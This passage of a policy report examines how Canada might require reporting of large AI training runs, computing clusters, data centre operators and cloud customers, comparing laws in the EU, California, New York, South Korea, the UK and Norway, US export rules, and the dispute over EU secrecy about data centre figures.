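| Site's electricity use for 10²⁶ FLOP | 122 GWh | 63 GWh |

This site would fall below the American cluster threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second with H100s but exceed it with GB200s, even though its power connection would be the same. The H100 site would also exceed the threshold if the owner counted operations on 8-bit numbers, which the chip performs about twice as fast.

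The two American thresholds fit together fairly well. A cluster with a maximum speed of 10²⁰ operations per second, running at 40% of that speed, would take 29 days to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. A government that preferred the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations could lower the cluster threshold to 10¹⁹ operations per second and get the same warning time.

Canada has at least one project large enough for such reporting to matter. Based on the estimate given earlier, the 54 MW expansion in Cambridge, Ontario, could hold the equivalent of about 67,000 H100s. If all of them were used to train one model, they would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about four days and 10²⁶ FLOP in about 43 days. In practice, customers may use many of the chips for other work.

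### What four laws require

The table compares the EU AI Act with three laws that set their threshold at 10²⁶. The California details come from the law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York details come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026. Some of the Korean details come from BSA's *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안* (2026), a software industry group's comments on a draft government notice.

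| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | South Korea AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Enforcement since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 22 January 2026 |
| Training threshold | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ | 10²⁶, plus two other conditions |
| Who reports | Developers | Developers, with more duties above US$500 million in revenue | As in California | Developers, and firms that modify a model enough to bring it under the law |
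| Main reports | Notice of a large model; records of computation and energy | Safety framework; report on each released model; risks from internal use | As in California, plus a statement of ownership | Results of risk assessment and risk management |
| Recipient | European Commission | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | The public and an office in the Department of Financial Services | Minister of Science and ICT |
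| Regular deadline | Notice within two weeks | On release; internal risks usually every three months | As in California; ownership every two years | Depends on the notice |
| Serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | First report within 24 hours, under the draft notice |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 30 million won for ignoring a corrective order |

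**European Union.** The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, including fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and computation used to generate training data. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that the model will pass it. Developers reserve chips for large runs well in advance, so the notice should often arrive before training ends. A developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite passing the threshold. The Commission must publish a list of the models classified as posing systemic risk.

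The AI Act also connects compute reporting with facility reporting, but only loosely. Developers of general-purpose models must keep records of the computation used in training, how long training took and how much energy the model consumed, and must give them to the Commission's AI Office on request. A developer that doesn't know the energy figure, for example because it rents chips and can't see the meter readings, may estimate it from the computation. But developers don't have to list the data centres they used, so officials can't easily compare their energy figures with the annual reports those sites file.

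Under California's SB 53, a model's training compute includes the original training run and any later training by the developer. The developer's report on a released model must cover matters such as its intended uses and supported languages. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They also send the state summaries of risks from models they use internally. These matter because a developer may use a powerful model for months before releasing it.

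Developers do not have to state in any of these reports how much computation they used, how many chips they have or where the chips are. A reader can infer that the developer believes its model passed 10²⁶ operations, but not by how much. The penalties apply only to developers above the revenue limit, so a start-up that had raised billions of dollars but had little revenue would have to publish a report on each model it released, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

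**New York.** The RAISE Act originally set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment cut both maximums by 90% and adopted California's revenue test. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

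Unlike California's law, the amended law still bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement listing its owners, offices and contacts. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, and the state will publish a list of the developers that have filed. This is close to a register, but of companies rather than models. The office that runs it can also add reporting requirements by regulation, so it could perhaps require developers to report the computation used in training without a new law.

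South Korea's AI Basic Act applies its safety duties to a model only if the model reaches a computation threshold, uses state-of-the-art technology and risks broad, serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. In January 2026, the government believed that no existing model met all three conditions, according to Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*. Epoch AI had already estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Korean officials either did not accept such estimates or thought the other two conditions ruled the models out. Developers will find it harder to predict how a ministry will interpret "state-of-the-art" than to calculate how much computation they used.

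The Korean penalty is also small, at about US$20,000, and the ministry is generally deferring fines for at least a year, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Such a fine is unlikely to worry a company that can afford a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, though an order to suspend a service might.

The draft Korean notice shows how hard it can be to count computation. It includes all computation related to training, such as data preparation and fine-tuning, but lets firms exclude work that did not materially improve the model. BSA objects that the notice does not define this exception. It also points out that a firm could push someone else's model over the threshold by fine-tuning it, and so become responsible for the whole model without knowing how the original developer trained it. If the original run took 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, the second firm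 would need to add only about 5% more to reach the threshold.

This objection seems right, but a government can address it and still keep the threshold. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies a model generally counts as its developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

### Why data centres rarely have to report

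If Cohere used the Cambridge site to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and released it in California, Cohere would have to publish a report, but CoreWeave, which operates the site, and the joint venture developing it would not. If customers used the chips only to run trained models, these laws would not require anyone to report the cluster.

The Korean Act has an article on data centres, but it is in the chapter on developing the AI industry, while the safety duties are in a separate chapter, according to the headings published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026).

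It makes sense to put most duties on developers, who know far more about their models than the companies that rent them computing clusters. But a government that hears only from developers can't tell who else has the means to train a large model, and it has little to check developers' reports against. If a developer failed to report a run, officials might find out only from an employee or an outside estimate. Reports from cluster owners would give officials a second source, just as utility sales figures give them a way to check the electricity use that data centre operators report.

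### Is computation a good threshold?

The main advantage of a threshold based on computation is that developers can estimate the computation before training starts. California's SB 53 requires the state's technology department to review the law's definitions every year and consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify this. A computation threshold does reasonably well on both criteria. It also spares most small companies, since few can afford enough chips to reach it.

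Critics respond that the amount of computation used to train a model is a poor measure of its risks. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by the American technology policy institute ITIF, calls Korea's compute threshold a blunt obligation and argues for oversight based on performance instead. A model trained to predict the weather could pass 10²⁶ FLOP without being dangerous, while a smaller one trained on biological data might help someone make a weapon.

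This is a strong argument against using computation to decide which models a government should ban or restrict. It is a weaker argument against a duty to report, because nobody can test a model's performance without knowing the model exists. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) similarly treats computation as a first filter for deciding which models deserve closer attention. The developer of a harmless weather model would then have to notify the government and perhaps answer some questions.

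Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP in two years, which would still be above the European threshold but far below the other three.

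V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, was an early example of a model that was competitive with leading American ones but would not have reached even the EU's threshold. It has 37 billion parameters active at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. The usual rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its main training run.

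Developers are spending more on computation, so a fixed threshold also covers more models every year. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted in 2024 that 10²⁶ operations was more than had been used to train all or virtually all models in use. Kumar and Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that 45 to 148 models would exceed 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 would exceed 10²⁵.

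These two trends call for opposite changes. A government that wants to keep track of a particular dangerous capability has to lower its threshold over time, while one that wants to hear only from the leading developers has to raise it. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold set relative to the largest training run so far would be more stable. If a law covered every model whose training run was at least a tenth of that size, it would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year. But a developer would need to know the size of its competitors' largest run, which they may keep secret. The regulator could solve this by publishing a new figure each year.

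**Computation after training.** A model can often solve harder problems if it has more time to work on each answer, and a company can run thousands of copies at once. Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this use of computation could weaken rules based on training computation, since a model below the training threshold might become much more capable when its user spends more on running it.

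Canada could count all training, including the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason at length, as California and the EU do. This would still leave out the computation customers use when they run a model. Cluster reports would cover that computation better, because a cluster's maximum speed is the same whether it trains models or answers requests. They would show where large-scale use is possible, but not which models were running or how well they performed.

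The American order counted only machines in one data centre, and the 2024 proposal counted only those with very fast links. A developer could avoid a cluster threshold by spreading its chips across sites with slower connections. Researchers have made training across sites easier by designing methods in which distant machines exchange data less often. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that runs spread over the internet were still about a thousand times smaller than the largest training runs, but were growing faster.

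A threshold for training runs is harder to avoid this way, because it applies to the total computation wherever it takes place. If a developer did 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of a run in Ontario and the same amount in Ohio, the run would pass 10²⁶ FLOP even though neither site did alone. It therefore makes sense to have both kinds of threshold, with the developer reporting the whole run and the cluster owner reporting the machines.

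Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that laws should apply to companies that spend heavily on AI research and development, rather than to individual models. A company can't avoid this test by training a slightly smaller model, and its safety practices usually apply to all its models. California and New York partly follow this approach by using revenue to decide which companies have heavier duties, but research spending would identify a well-funded start-up better than revenue would. Neither test works for computing clusters, because a cloud company could own one without developing any AI itself.

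Korea's science ministry set up a group in March 2026 to study improvements to the Act. BSA, a member of the group, expects it to review whether cumulative computation is still the right basis for the threshold. Canada could put its threshold in a regulation and require a yearly review, so that Parliament would not have to pass a new law whenever the technology changed.

### What a Canadian duty would add

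The Canadian government can read what developers publish under the American and European laws, but it has no right to see what they file in confidence. California exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from its public records law. The state can pass incident reports to the US federal government and its own agencies, but the law does not mention foreign governments. New York has discretion to share reports with "other governmental entities", which might include Canadian ones.

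A Canadian law that only copied SB 53 would give officials the right to receive such reports directly, but much of the content would repeat documents developers already publish. Collecting what the other laws leave out would be more useful. Canada could require notice of a large run before training starts, as the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed, and require cluster owners to report each cluster's location and maximum speed.

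Few clusters in Canada would pass the American threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second today. A cluster of GB200 chips needs about 72 MW of computing equipment to reach that speed, and Canada had about 337 MW of AI data centre capacity in July 2026, enough for at most four clusters of that size. At a threshold of 10¹⁹, a cluster would need only about 7 MW, and the same capacity could hold up to 46. The actual numbers would be lower, because some of the capacity consists of smaller clusters and some of the power goes to cooling, so a small office could handle the reports at either threshold.

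The 10²⁰ threshold would make sense if the aim were to find sites that could train a leading model within a month or so. The lower threshold would cover more of the clusters that universities and smaller firms use, but it would also account for improvements in algorithms. With either threshold, the rule should specify the numerical precision and treat linked buildings as one cluster.

The government could put the developers' reports in a national register of large models. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposes that developers give a public body basic information about their large models in confidence. Developers would not need a licence, but officials would know which models existed and whom to ask about them. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea, drawing on registers in other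 industries.

Of the two closest existing lists, New York's will include developers but not their models, and the EU's will include models that pose systemic risk but will not show how much computation each one took. A Canadian register could record the developer, the total computation, the dates of training and the sites used. An official could use the sites and dates to check whether a run was physically plausible. For example, if a developer reported training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in ten days on 80 MW of GB200s, either the figures would be wrong or the developer would have used other sites as well.

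Canada would also have to decide which developers must register. If the duty covered only training in Canada, a company could avoid it by renting chips in another country, and most of the leading models that Canadians use would be missing from the register. If it also covered models offered to Canadian customers, the register would include nearly all the leading developers, but some might delay releasing a model in Canada to avoid the extra work. Canada could reduce that risk by accepting a copy of the notice a developer had sent to the European Commission. California similarly lets developers meet its incident reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule that the state has approved.

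A model register would still depend on developers to report their own models. A company that rented chips in Canada to train a model in secret would not register it, and the cluster's owner could truthfully report the machines without saying who was using them. To find that company, officials would also need records of who rents large amounts of computing power.

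## Registering operators and identifying cloud customers

Security laws can fill two gaps in the reports described so far by requiring a register of the firms that run data centres and identity checks on cloud customers. With a register, officials know whom to contact when a data centre fails. Under customer identification rules, cloud providers must check who rents their computing power and, in some cases, tell the government. Norway has a public register, the EU has a confidential one, and the United Kingdom is close to passing a law that would create another. Customer checks have made less progress. The United States proposed them in January 2024 but had not adopted them a year later, when President Trump revoked one of the two orders behind the proposal.

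### Registration in the UK, Norway and the EU

The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would add data centres to the essential services that must meet the UK's 2018 security rules. The House of Lords is due to consider the bill again on 7 December 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). After the bill becomes law, its data centre duties will still need further regulations before they start.

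Norway's rules took effect on 1 January 2025, and existing operators had until 1 July 2025 to register. The digitalisation ministry's regulation, *Forskrift om datasenter* (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, 2024), sets out what they must file. The EU's NIS2 Directive, a 2022 cyber security law, covers data centre providers along with many other industries. Member states had to apply it from October 2024, though many were late.

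| | UK bill | Norway | EU (NIS2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial sites covered | 1 MW of IT load or more | All | Those of medium-sized and large firms |
| In-house sites covered | 10 MW of IT load or more | Above 0.5 MW of subscribed power | None |
| Regulator | Ofcom, the communications regulator | Nkom, the communications authority | National authorities; the EU agency ENISA keeps the register |
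| Registration | Within three months of coming under the law | Before opening | Deadline for existing firms was January 2025 |
| Changes | Within 7 days | Within two weeks | Within three months |
| Incident reports | Within 24 hours, then in full within 72 | Without undue delay | Within 24 hours, then 72, with a final report a month later |
| Maximum fine | £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 5% of turnover | At least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for the most important firms |
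| Public list | Not required by the registration clause | Yes | No |

The figures for British fines come from the UK government's *Enforcement* (2025), which also describes a lower maximum of £10 million or 2% of turnover for less serious breaches. The higher maximum would be £40 million for a company with £1 billion in turnover.

The thresholds measure different things. NIS2 generally covers firms with at least 50 staff, or with both a turnover and a balance sheet above €10 million, so it can include a large firm's small site. These three examples show the effect:

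| Site | UK bill | Norway | NIS2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 MW colocation site, 60 staff | No | Yes | Yes |
| 6 MW site that a bank runs for itself | No | Yes | No, though the bank has its own security duties |
| 100 MW colocation site | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The British threshold depends on IT load, which official documents define in two ways. The bill as introduced defines it as the maximum power available for computing equipment. The UK government's factsheet *Data centres*, updated in March 2026, describes it as the power supplied to installed equipment in normal operation. A building that could power 1.5 MW of servers but had only 0.8 MW installed would be covered under the bill's definition but probably not under the factsheet's. The law's wording would prevail, but a Canadian form should give operators a single definition.

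A size threshold can also miss small but important sites. The factsheet describes how two data centres serving a hospital trust failed in the July 2022 heatwave, taking down most clinical systems at three hospitals. If a hospital owns such a site and uses it only for its own work, the bill's data centre rules would apply only if the site is 10 MW or larger. The minister Kanishka Narayan gave MPs a partial answer, saying that smaller sites supplying essential services could come under the bill's rules for critical suppliers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026).

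In August, Baroness Kidron, a member of the Lords, proposed an amendment that would cover a site of any size if Ofcom thought an incident there would seriously affect the economy or daily life (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026). Norway already lets Nkom order particularly important sites below its threshold to register.

British operators would also have to report near misses, meaning incidents that could have had a significant impact. If a cooling system failed on a hot day but the backup started in time, the operator might have to tell Ofcom even though no customer noticed. These reports could show which faults are common across the industry, which yearly energy forms cannot show.

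### What officials learn from a register

The British list would contain little information about data centres. Under the bill as introduced, an operator must provide its name, its registered or principal office, its directors' or partners' names, and contact details. It doesn't have to say where its data centres are, how many it has or how large they are. Ofcom could demand more from individual firms, and ministers could add to the required details later, but the basic list could not be used to settle a dispute like the one over how many data centres Canada has.

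Norway asks for much more. Its form has 11 items, including:

- the physical location of each data centre
- the electrical capacity the operator subscribes to
- the services it offers
- its public-sector customers in Norway
- the estimated share of its power that will go to cryptocurrency mining
- a representative who can meet officials in person and has the authority to act

Registration doesn't give Nkom a veto. An operator can open as soon as it has sent the form, and Nkom states in slides published by Datacenter Forum that this is "not an approval scheme". This makes the duty hard to portray as an obstacle to investment. Singapore went further in October 2026, when its parliament passed a law requiring licences for about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres. Lee (2026) reports in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* that operators could face action for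 missing their economic promises as well as for breaking the rules.

Norway's register listed 115 data centres and 61 commercial operators on 7 August 2026, according to *Datasenternæringen i Norge*, a factsheet from the Norwegian research institute Fafo. Fafo combined the register with grid records and found that only 14 of those operators had sites with more than 5 MW of connected capacity. The five largest operators had about two-thirds of the connected capacity. Canadian researchers can't produce a similar breakdown from official records.

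The question about cryptocurrency was also useful. The Tydal site has the largest grid connection on Fafo's list, at 180 MW, and uses 33% of its electricity for mining. Two sites in Eide use 97% of theirs for mining. Without these figures, an analyst might mistake all three for potential AI sites. The Logic's reporters faced the same problem when they sorted Canada's sites by use.

Norway claims to have been the first European country with a national data centre register, according to the trade publication DCD, which says another aim was to discourage cryptocurrency miners. The regulator, Nkom, also supervises operators. In autumn 2025 it reviewed documents from 17 operators chosen to represent the industry, according to its *Tilsynsrapport kartleggingstilsyn datasenter 2025*. It can also order an operator to pay for an independent security audit.

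Canada's new cyber security act, covered earlier, won't produce a list like Norway's.

### Who is renting the computers?

Norway's form asks for the names of public-sector customers but not private ones, and the government sees this as a security problem. Its data centre strategy, *An industry that contributes to a more secure and prepared Norway*, says foreign states pose as legitimate businesses to rent servers in Norwegian data centres. They can then use those servers to attack targets in Norway and abroad.

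In January 2025, the Norwegian government proposed requiring data centre operators to keep up-to-date names and contact details for their customers and disclose them to certain authorities on set conditions (*Forslag til endringer i datasenterforskriften (nasjonal sikkerhet og kriminalitetsbekjempelse i datasentre)*, 2025). Most customer records would stay with the operator until an authority had a reason to ask for them.

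The American proposal of January 2024 combined that approach with automatic reports on AI training. The Commerce Department wanted US cloud providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, regardless of account size. Providers would collect each customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, source of payment and IP addresses. They would keep these records and certify to the department each year that their checks met the rules.

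A provider would also have had to report, within 15 days, any transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would have included the customer's name, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of accelerator and the security measures protecting the model.

The proposal rested on two executive orders: one on customer identification, which Trump signed in January 2021, and Biden's 2023 AI order, which supported the training reports. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule, so the training reports lost their main legal basis. The 2021 order on customer checks remained in place.

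Canadian companies would have counted as foreign customers. If Cohere had rented chips in Cambridge, Ontario, directly from CoreWeave's American company and used them for a large enough training run, CoreWeave might have had to report the run to the US government. The Canadian government would have had no right to the same information, even though the building, the chips and the customer were all in Canada.

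### American export rules in Canadian buildings

US export law can still apply to a chip after it leaves the United States. It covers American-made chips and many advanced chips, including Nvidia's, that foreign factories make with American technology. A typical Canadian company doesn't need a US licence to install these chips in Canada. But a company whose parent is based in China generally does, even for a site in Ontario, and so does anyone who wants to send the chips from Canada to China.

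When a licence is needed, the Commerce Department can attach conditions, such as limits on who may use the chips or a requirement to report where they are. The seller usually passes these conditions on in its contract with the buyer. Canadian officials don't have to enforce the conditions, because the United States can fine a company that breaks them or cut off its supply of chips. For a cloud provider that depends on Nvidia, losing access to new chips could be worse than any Canadian fine.

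Export law can also make a provider check its customers, even when no rule explicitly requires it to identify them. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that cloud providers may need a licence to let companies based in China train AI models, if the providers know that the models will support weapons programmes or military intelligence. A Canadian provider can't follow that warning unless it knows who its customers are and roughly what they are doing.

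The AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have gone further. It required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere but made exceptions for companies based in Canada and 17 other allied countries and territories. Those companies could also get general approval to build data centres in many other countries if they took security measures and reported regularly to the department.

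A company with this approval could put no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the United States and the allied group, and no more than 7% in any one of those other countries. A Canadian firm with 100,000 identical chips could therefore have put at most 7,000 in one such country. To prove that it complied, the firm would have had to account for all its chips, including those in Canada. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

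Members of Congress have since proposed separate bills on remote access and chip location. Export law controls the shipment of a chip but generally not the rental of computing time on it from another country. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let the Commerce Department control such rentals by users from China and some other countries. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location. It would also require exporters to tell the department if they learned that chips had been diverted.

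Neither measure would create a Canadian record. If location checks applied to chips sold to Canada, the exporter would report a missing chip to Washington, and Ottawa would find out only if American officials or the company shared the information. Some sharing between allies is plausible. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, Britain plans to limit international sharing under its own bill to European partners and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Canada.

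### What one provider would file

Suppose an American cloud company runs the 100 MW example site and rents out its 57,000 H100s. A Canadian start-up rents half of them to train a model using 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take about 102 days at the efficiency assumed earlier. The table shows what the cloud company would file if each regime applied to the site and the American proposal had become law.

| Duty | What the company would file | Would the filing name the start-up? |
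|---|---|---|
| UK registration | Its name, office, directors and contact details | No |
| Norwegian registration | The site's location, services and 100 MW of subscribed power; its public-sector customers; 0% mining | No |
| NIS2 registration | Its name, type of service, offices, contacts, countries served and internet address ranges | No |
| US customer checks | A yearly certificate that it verifies foreign customers | No, the company would keep that record |
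| US training report | The start-up's identity and payment details, 10²⁶ FLOP, the 102-day schedule, H100s and security measures | Yes, if the model met the rule's technical conditions |

The training report is the only way officials would learn about the run without having to ask. The registers would still help, because officials who suspected something at the site would know whom to call.

### Are customer checks worth it?

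Energy data can't replace customer records. The meter at the example site might show about the same yearly total whether one company trained a model for months or thousands of companies used the chips for ordinary work. Customer records would show which it was, and could reveal that one group had rented chips at several sites. They would also help investigators trace a cyberattack launched from rented servers, since such an attack may use too little electricity to stand out in energy data.

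The main objection to identifying customers is privacy. A record of payment details and internet addresses can reveal a lot about a small customer, and a large collection of such records would be a target for hackers. The Norwegian proposal has a chapter on its constitutional and human rights limits. Identifying every customer is hard to justify if the aim is to find large training runs, because very few customers can afford one.

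A threshold based on how much computing power a customer rents would exclude nearly everyone else. Under the earlier assumptions, Canada's 337 MW of AI data centre capacity could power about 193,000 H100s. The last column shows how many customers could rent each amount at the same time if they rented all of those chips between them.

| H100s rented | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Most customers possible in Canada |
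|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 289 days | 7.9 years | 192 |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 19 |
| 50,000 | 6 days | 58 days | 3 |

A duty that started at the equivalent of 10,000 H100s would therefore affect fewer than 20 customers at a time, so its cost should be low. Providers probably know most of these customers already. At an assumed price of US$2 per chip per hour, 10,000 chips cost US$14.4 million a month, and few companies would extend that much credit to a customer they didn't know. But a threshold this high would do nothing about the Norwegian problem, since a foreign intelligence service needs only a few servers to launch an attack. To address that problem, it makes more sense for operators to keep basic records of all customers and disclose them only when an authority has good grounds to ask.

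Knowing who pays the bill isn't always enough, because the foreign states that Norway describes pose as legitimate businesses and could probably supply a convincing name and address. For the largest rentals, a provider would also have to find out who owns the customer and what the computing is for. A well-prepared front company might still pass these checks, but it would leave records that investigators could use later.

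Customers could also avoid the checks by renting through resellers. A company that wanted 57,000 chips could rent 9,500 through each of six resellers and stay below a threshold of 10,000. If all the chips were in one data centre, the provider might notice that the six accounts had asked for fast links between their machines. Spreading the accounts over several providers would make the arrangement harder to detect, but the slower links would also make training harder. The American proposal required US providers to make sure their foreign resellers identified customers too, and to stop dealing with resellers that refused. A Canadian rule would need a similar duty, and would have to count accounts under common control as one customer.

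Some customers might also leave to avoid the checks, since Canada has a small share of the world's computing power and they could rent chips elsewhere. This risk would be greatest if Canada demanded details that no other country required. If Canada accepted the records that providers already keep to comply with American export rules, lawful customers would have little extra to disclose.

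## Who should see the data and how reports are checked

The disclosure rules described so far differ widely in who may read the reports, and most require little checking of the figures. The EU keeps reports on individual sites secret, which violates the public's right to environmental information, according to a complaint to an international committee. Canadian law doesn't require such complete secrecy, but operators could contest the release of many figures unless Parliament decided in advance which ones would be public. Officials can easily check reported electricity and water use against utility meters, but they need other evidence to find power generated on site or to count chips.

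### Arguments for secrecy and for publication

Landmark Chambers' *The EU Data Centre Regulation* quotes Microsoft's reasons for secrecy from its comments on the draft of the EU's 2024 regulation. Microsoft argued that a site's electricity use and data traffic show competitors which markets are growing, and so where to invest. It also warned that an attacker who knew a site's total bandwidth could work out how much traffic would overwhelm the site, and that some sites hold government data at confidential locations.

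The warning about bandwidth is convincing, but a town has little use for that figure, so a government can choose not to collect it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), the March draft of the EU's rating rules, removes data traffic from the form. It also exempts sites that serve only defence and civil protection. An attacker would learn much less from a yearly electricity total than from bandwidth, especially about a large building visible from the road.

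Competition is a more serious concern, because a rival can estimate a site's computing capacity from its electricity use. Yearly reporting limits the damage because the figures are old by the time anyone reads them. If operators file in May for the previous calendar year, the January figures are 16 months old.

Colocation customers also have an interest in secrecy. A building's electricity total reveals almost nothing about any one customer when 50 share the building, but if a single customer fills it, rivals could use the total to follow that customer's growth from year to year. However, many of the largest AI sites have a single main customer, so exempting such sites would leave out the ones that matter most to grid planners and neighbours.

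The main argument for publishing figures for each site is that residents can't judge a data centre from a national average. When a developer asks to expand, the council and its voters need to know whether the first phase used as much water as the developer had forecast. Researchers need the figures too. Alex de Vries-Gao, who studies AI's environmental footprint at VU Amsterdam, has had to rely mostly on aggregated data. Publication may also push operators to improve, because neighbours and investors can compare sites. It isn't clear how strong that pressure would be, since few sites' figures have ever been public.

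### Europe's secrecy clause

The Energy Efficiency Directive exempts business secrets from publication. Article 5(5) of the European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 goes further by requiring the Commission and national governments to keep confidential "all information and key performance indicators for individual data centres" in the European database. It also classifies all this information as commercially sensitive under the EU's access-to-information laws.

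The clause covers a site's name, owner and municipality as well as its energy and water use, so a resident can't use the database to find out whether a nearby data centre has filed a report.

*How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) reports that the clause was not in the Commission's first draft of December 2023, which stated only that the data would be "published in aggregated form". In early 2024, Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, each proposed the same new article to prevent anyone from getting the figures through an access-to-information request. The final text, published in March 2024, included their article almost word for word.

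The Commission rejects the accusation that it copied the industry's text, according to The Star's *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact* (2026). It told Schmidt and Joyner that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. That is true of the database, which displays only totals, but officials could still have answered a request for data about one site. Article 5(5) prevents them from doing so. In the Commission's favour, Landmark Chambers notes that the Commission received more than a hundred submissions and turned down other changes the industry had asked for, but it could not find a detailed explanation of why the Commission accepted this one.

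In early 2025 a senior Commission official reminded national authorities by email that the clause also applied to them. Journalists and researchers soon had their requests refused. *Data Centre Silence* (2026), by the Dutch non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, describes how its reporters asked all 27 member states for the full set of figures and met a "wall of silence".

In February 2026, Charis Papaevangelou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, filed a narrower request for data on Greek sites with the names removed. The Commission also cited Article 5(5) in response to this request. Removing names may not hide a large site, because anyone who knows which data centre is the biggest in the country could probably pick out its figures.

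According to Schmidt and Joyner's sources, the Commission feared that operators would stop reporting if each site's figures became public. But reporting has been poor even with those figures kept secret. Only about a third of sites reported in the first round, and the Uptime Institute found that worries about confidentiality compromised the second.

This may be partly because the clause protects data only after they reach the government. It doesn't help colocation operators whose tenants consider their figures too sensitive to share even with the landlord. The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* (2026), also notes this problem.

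Governments can also require complete reports without publishing everything in them. Dutch operators that withheld figures from the public as trade secrets still had to give them to the government, according to the Green Web Foundation's *An EED update*.

### The legal challenge

The Aarhus Convention, a treaty that the EU joined in 2005, gives people a right to environmental information. A government can withhold information to protect a company's legitimate commercial interests, but it must interpret this exception narrowly and consider the public interest in disclosure.

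Landmark Chambers cites two decisions that make Article 5(5) hard to defend. In case C-266/09, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2010 that authorities have to weigh these interests in each case. Legislators can set criteria for the weighing but can't do it themselves. The Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee, which reviews whether governments follow the treaty, later found that Slovakia had broken it by declaring whole categories of nuclear information confidential. Article 5(5) seems to do the same for data centre information.

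The Commission based the clause on commercial interests rather than the treaty's separate exception for public security, so Microsoft's warnings about attacks do little to support it. Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate EU transparency rules. Members of the European Parliament have called the clause unlawful, according to Investigate Europe's *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*.

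Papaevangelou goes further, arguing in the request that commercial interests can't justify withholding the data at all, because energy and water figures are information on emissions. This argument relies on a 2016 judgment in which the court interpreted "emissions" broadly. It is less certain, since the court also held that a mere link to emissions isn't enough. Generator exhaust would qualify, and waste heat might, but a site uses grid electricity and tap water rather than emitting them.

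The Commission's new rating label is only a partial concession, because the March draft keeps all other information about a site confidential. In September 2026, Lighthouse Reports took its complaint to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee. *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (Lighthouse Reports, 2026) objects that the labels give efficiency ratios instead of the actual figures the Commission holds.

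The committee was due to decide in November whether to admit the complaint (Stanciuc, 2026, *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres' energy and water use*). Even if the newsroom wins, the committee can't strike down an EU regulation, so the Commission would have to amend it or an EU court would have to annul the clause.

### What Canadian law would allow

Canada is not a party to the Aarhus Convention. Public access to the data would depend on the Canadian law under which officials collected it.

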